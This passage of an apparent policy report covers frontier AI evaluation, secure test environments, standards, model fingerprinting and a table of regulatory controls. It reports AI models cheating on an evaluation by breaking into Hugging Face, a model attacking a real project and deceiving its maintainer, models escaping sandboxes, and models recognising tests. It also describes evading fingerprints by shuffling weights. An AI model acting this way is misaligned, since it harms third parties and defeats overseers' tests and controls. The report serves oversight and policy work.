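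Testers can also mistake a refusal for inability. A model that declines a hacking task may still be able to do it, so testers usually switch its safeguards off. High scores can also mislead if a model has seen the answers or found a way to cheat. According to Stan, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July to cheat on an evaluation.

### Test environments that hold

Testing a model with its safeguards off and with internet access is realistic but dangerous. In a hacking test the UK institute ran this way in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

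The institute later replayed the scenario many times and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the model's judgement to keep a test within its limits. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test, which is another reason a low score may understate the risk in real use.

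A safer test runs on a closed network with copies of the websites and services the model might need. Staff block all outgoing connections except those they have approved, watch the model as it works, and can stop it at once. Software barriers are not enough for the strongest models. OpenAI's model escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and Meta's Muse Spark escaped through a contractor's mistake. Physical separation from the internet would have stopped both escapes.

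Cutting the agent off from the internet would also make the test less realistic, because an agent that can't look anything up will do worse than the same agent in a criminal's hands. The evaluator therefore has to build a convincing imitation of the internet and keep it up to date. That takes engineers, and the EU's whole safety unit has about 40 people.

Testing weights for the worst case is also difficult because the evaluator has to retrain the model. If the developer sends over the weights, the evaluator becomes another target for thieves. If the evaluator works at the developer's premises, the weights stay there, but the evaluator depends on the developer's equipment. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. That arrangement would suit this kind of test, as long as the teams bring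 their own questions and keep their own records.

### Which standards are finished?

Laws still mostly use training compute to determine which developers to watch. NTIA accepted such measures of size only as a first filter, because it had seen a version of Meta's Llama 3, with about a ninth as many weights, beat the older Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

A capability threshold would track the danger more closely than a compute threshold. Governments could still use compute to decide who must test a model, then use the results to decide what happens to it. They would first have to agree on a test and a score for each danger. The American threshold for hacking is classified. Martino Lena writes that in Europe the meaning of compliance, and even of "frontier", still depends partly on developers' own criteria.

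Governments also need to define when a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission's guideline is based on how much computation the change took, so it misses changes that remove safeguards with little computation. A better rule might treat a model as new if the change moves it past a capability threshold or removes a protection that the original test relied on. Regulators could apply that rule to businesses that sell modified models, but they could hardly apply it to every hobbyist who uploads one.

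Reporting formats are a smaller problem and probably easier to solve. New York and California set different reporting deadlines and define incidents differently. A common form would let agencies compare reports and recognise when two describe the same event. Martino Lena would go further, with a public list of the judgements behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Developers could still make these judgements as they liked, but they would have to show that they had made them.

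Several bodies have finished useful documents, though none of them fixes a level of capability at which a government should act.

| Body | What it has finished | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks (2023) and a version for generative AI (2024) | How dangerous is too dangerous |
| ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on how an organisation manages its AI | Whether any particular model is safe |
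| Experts appointed by the European Commission | The code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Developers set their own levels of acceptable risk |
| Open Source Security Foundation | A method for signing model files (2025) | Copies that somebody has altered |
| SPDX and CycloneDX, two software inventory projects | Formats for listing the models inside a product | Nothing makes most suppliers fill them in |

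The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their first deadline for the standards that support the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. The Commission proposed postponing those rules and, Christoph notes, tied the proposal to the standards' readiness. The postponement has since become law, Politis reports, and the rules for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. The standards concern products, so even the finished versions won't specify how to test a frontier model.

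### Recognising a model and its copies

Hashes identify exact copies of a model file with practically no chance of error, but finding modified copies takes other methods.

If the platform holds both files, it can compare their weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the two sets remain very similar. Someone can hide this similarity by shuffling the units within a layer and reconnecting them, which makes the file look different without changing the model's answers. Researchers have designed comparisons that ignore such shuffling, but these comparisons require access to the weights.

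When a model runs on somebody else's server, an investigator can only send it questions and study the answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) used as few as eight questions to identify which of 42 model versions was answering, with over 95 percent accuracy. The method works for models already on its list. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested whether a service was running the model it advertised. With about ten answers to each prompt, the test typically caught an altered model 77 percent of the time. When applied to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, it found 11 whose answers did not match those produced by Meta's published weights.

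Those figures come from services that were not trying to hide. A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model, for example by training it to give a particular odd reply to a secret question. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten such schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) and got past all of them while leaving the models useful.

False alarms would be a burden even if nobody tried to evade the tests. Hugging Face hosts 200,000 or more text-generating models. If a test wrongly matched 1 percent of them to a banned model, the platform's staff would have to clear at least 2,000 by hand. The tests are accurate enough to help inspectors choose which models to examine, but not to justify deleting a model automatically.

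Signatures and provenance records let a hospital confirm that it has the developer's original file and not a version somebody has tampered with. They don't stop people from distributing banned copies, because a distributor can leave the signature off.

### Eligible users, downloads and incidents

Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners in June because it had no quick way to check nationality. Every EU country is due to offer a better tool, a digital identity wallet, by the end of 2026. The wallet lets people prove one fact about themselves, such as their age, without handing over a passport. A host could use it to check residence or nationality without building a database of identity documents, but not for users in San Francisco, who have no such wallet.

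Deciding who is eligible can be harder than checking identity. Suppose a hospital wants early access to a strong hacking model to look for flaws in its own systems. It can prove that it is a hospital, but it can't know whether that qualifies it until the government publishes criteria.

Download counts roughly indicate a model's popularity, but they are a poor measure of how many people have a copy. One company may download the same file hundreds of times as its servers restart, while a university may download it once and share it with thousands of students. The platform's count also leaves out copies shared over file-sharing networks. A rising count means that a government considering a ban has little time to act, but it doesn't identify who would have to comply.

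Incident tracking depends on people reporting incidents. The AI Office has opened separate channels for the public, for employees of AI companies, and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These businesses may be the most useful source, because they see how a model behaves in ordinary work. In the United States, the AI Action Plan calls for a centre through which banks, utilities and others would share reports of AI-enabled attacks, so that others could fix the same weakness. IFP found that a limited version of CAISI could contribute very little to setting up this centre.

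### What exists and what is missing

In the table below, "exists" means someone already uses the item for this purpose. "Partial" means it works only in some countries, for some companies, or against people who aren't trying to evade it. The ratings are judgements as of early December 2026.

| Control | Capacity | Tool | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Investigators: partial | Shipment and location records: partial | Limits on chip performance: exists |
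| Customer checks by cloud companies | Staff to trace owners: partial | Reliable ownership records: partial | General identity rule: missing |
| Chips that report their own use | Inspectors: missing | Tamper-resistant chips: missing | Reporting format: missing |
| Compute thresholds | Office to receive notices: partial | Compute estimates and billing records: exists | Rule for counting later training: partial |
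| Limits on training data | Specialists to classify data: partial | Data filters: partial | Security levels for data: missing |
| Safety plans and incident reports | Staff to check claims: partial | Reporting channels: partial | Common format: missing |
| Testing before release | Skilled evaluators: partial | Secure, realistic test environments: partial | Public capability thresholds: missing |
| Blocking a release | Regulator with the power: partial | Access before release: partial | Agreed level of unacceptable risk: missing |
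| Switching off a hosted model | Clear legal authority: partial | Off-switch: exists | Scale for the seriousness of a bypass: partial |
| Limiting who uses a hosted model | Staff to vet organisations: partial | Check on eligibility: partial | Public criteria for trusted partners: missing |
| Protecting weights from theft | Security inspectors: partial | Encryption and transfer limits: exists | Binding security levels: partial |
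| Stopping distillation | Investigators at the host: exists | Detection across accounts: partial | Rule on what is unlawful: missing |
| Worst-case test of open weights | Evaluators able to retrain a model: partial | Methods of elicitation: partial | Margin for later improvement: missing |
| Removing published copies | Platform staff: partial | Hashes for exact copies: exists; recognition of altered ones: partial | Definition of a modified copy: partial |
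| Ban on business use | Auditors: missing | Record of models in use: partial | Inventory formats: exists |
| Controls on hosts of open models | Large cloud companies: exists | Usage records and filters: exists | Duty to keep filters on: missing |
| Rules on use, and liability | Courts and regulators: exists | Logs of what a model did: partial | Standards for high-risk uses: partial |
| Faster software repair | Maintainers: partial | AI that finds flaws: exists | Disclosure procedure: exists |
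| Screening of DNA orders | Government testers of screening systems: partial | Screening software: exists | Rule covering all suppliers: missing |
| International limit on releases | Inspectors: missing | Way to detect secret models: missing | Shared definition of a covered model: missing |
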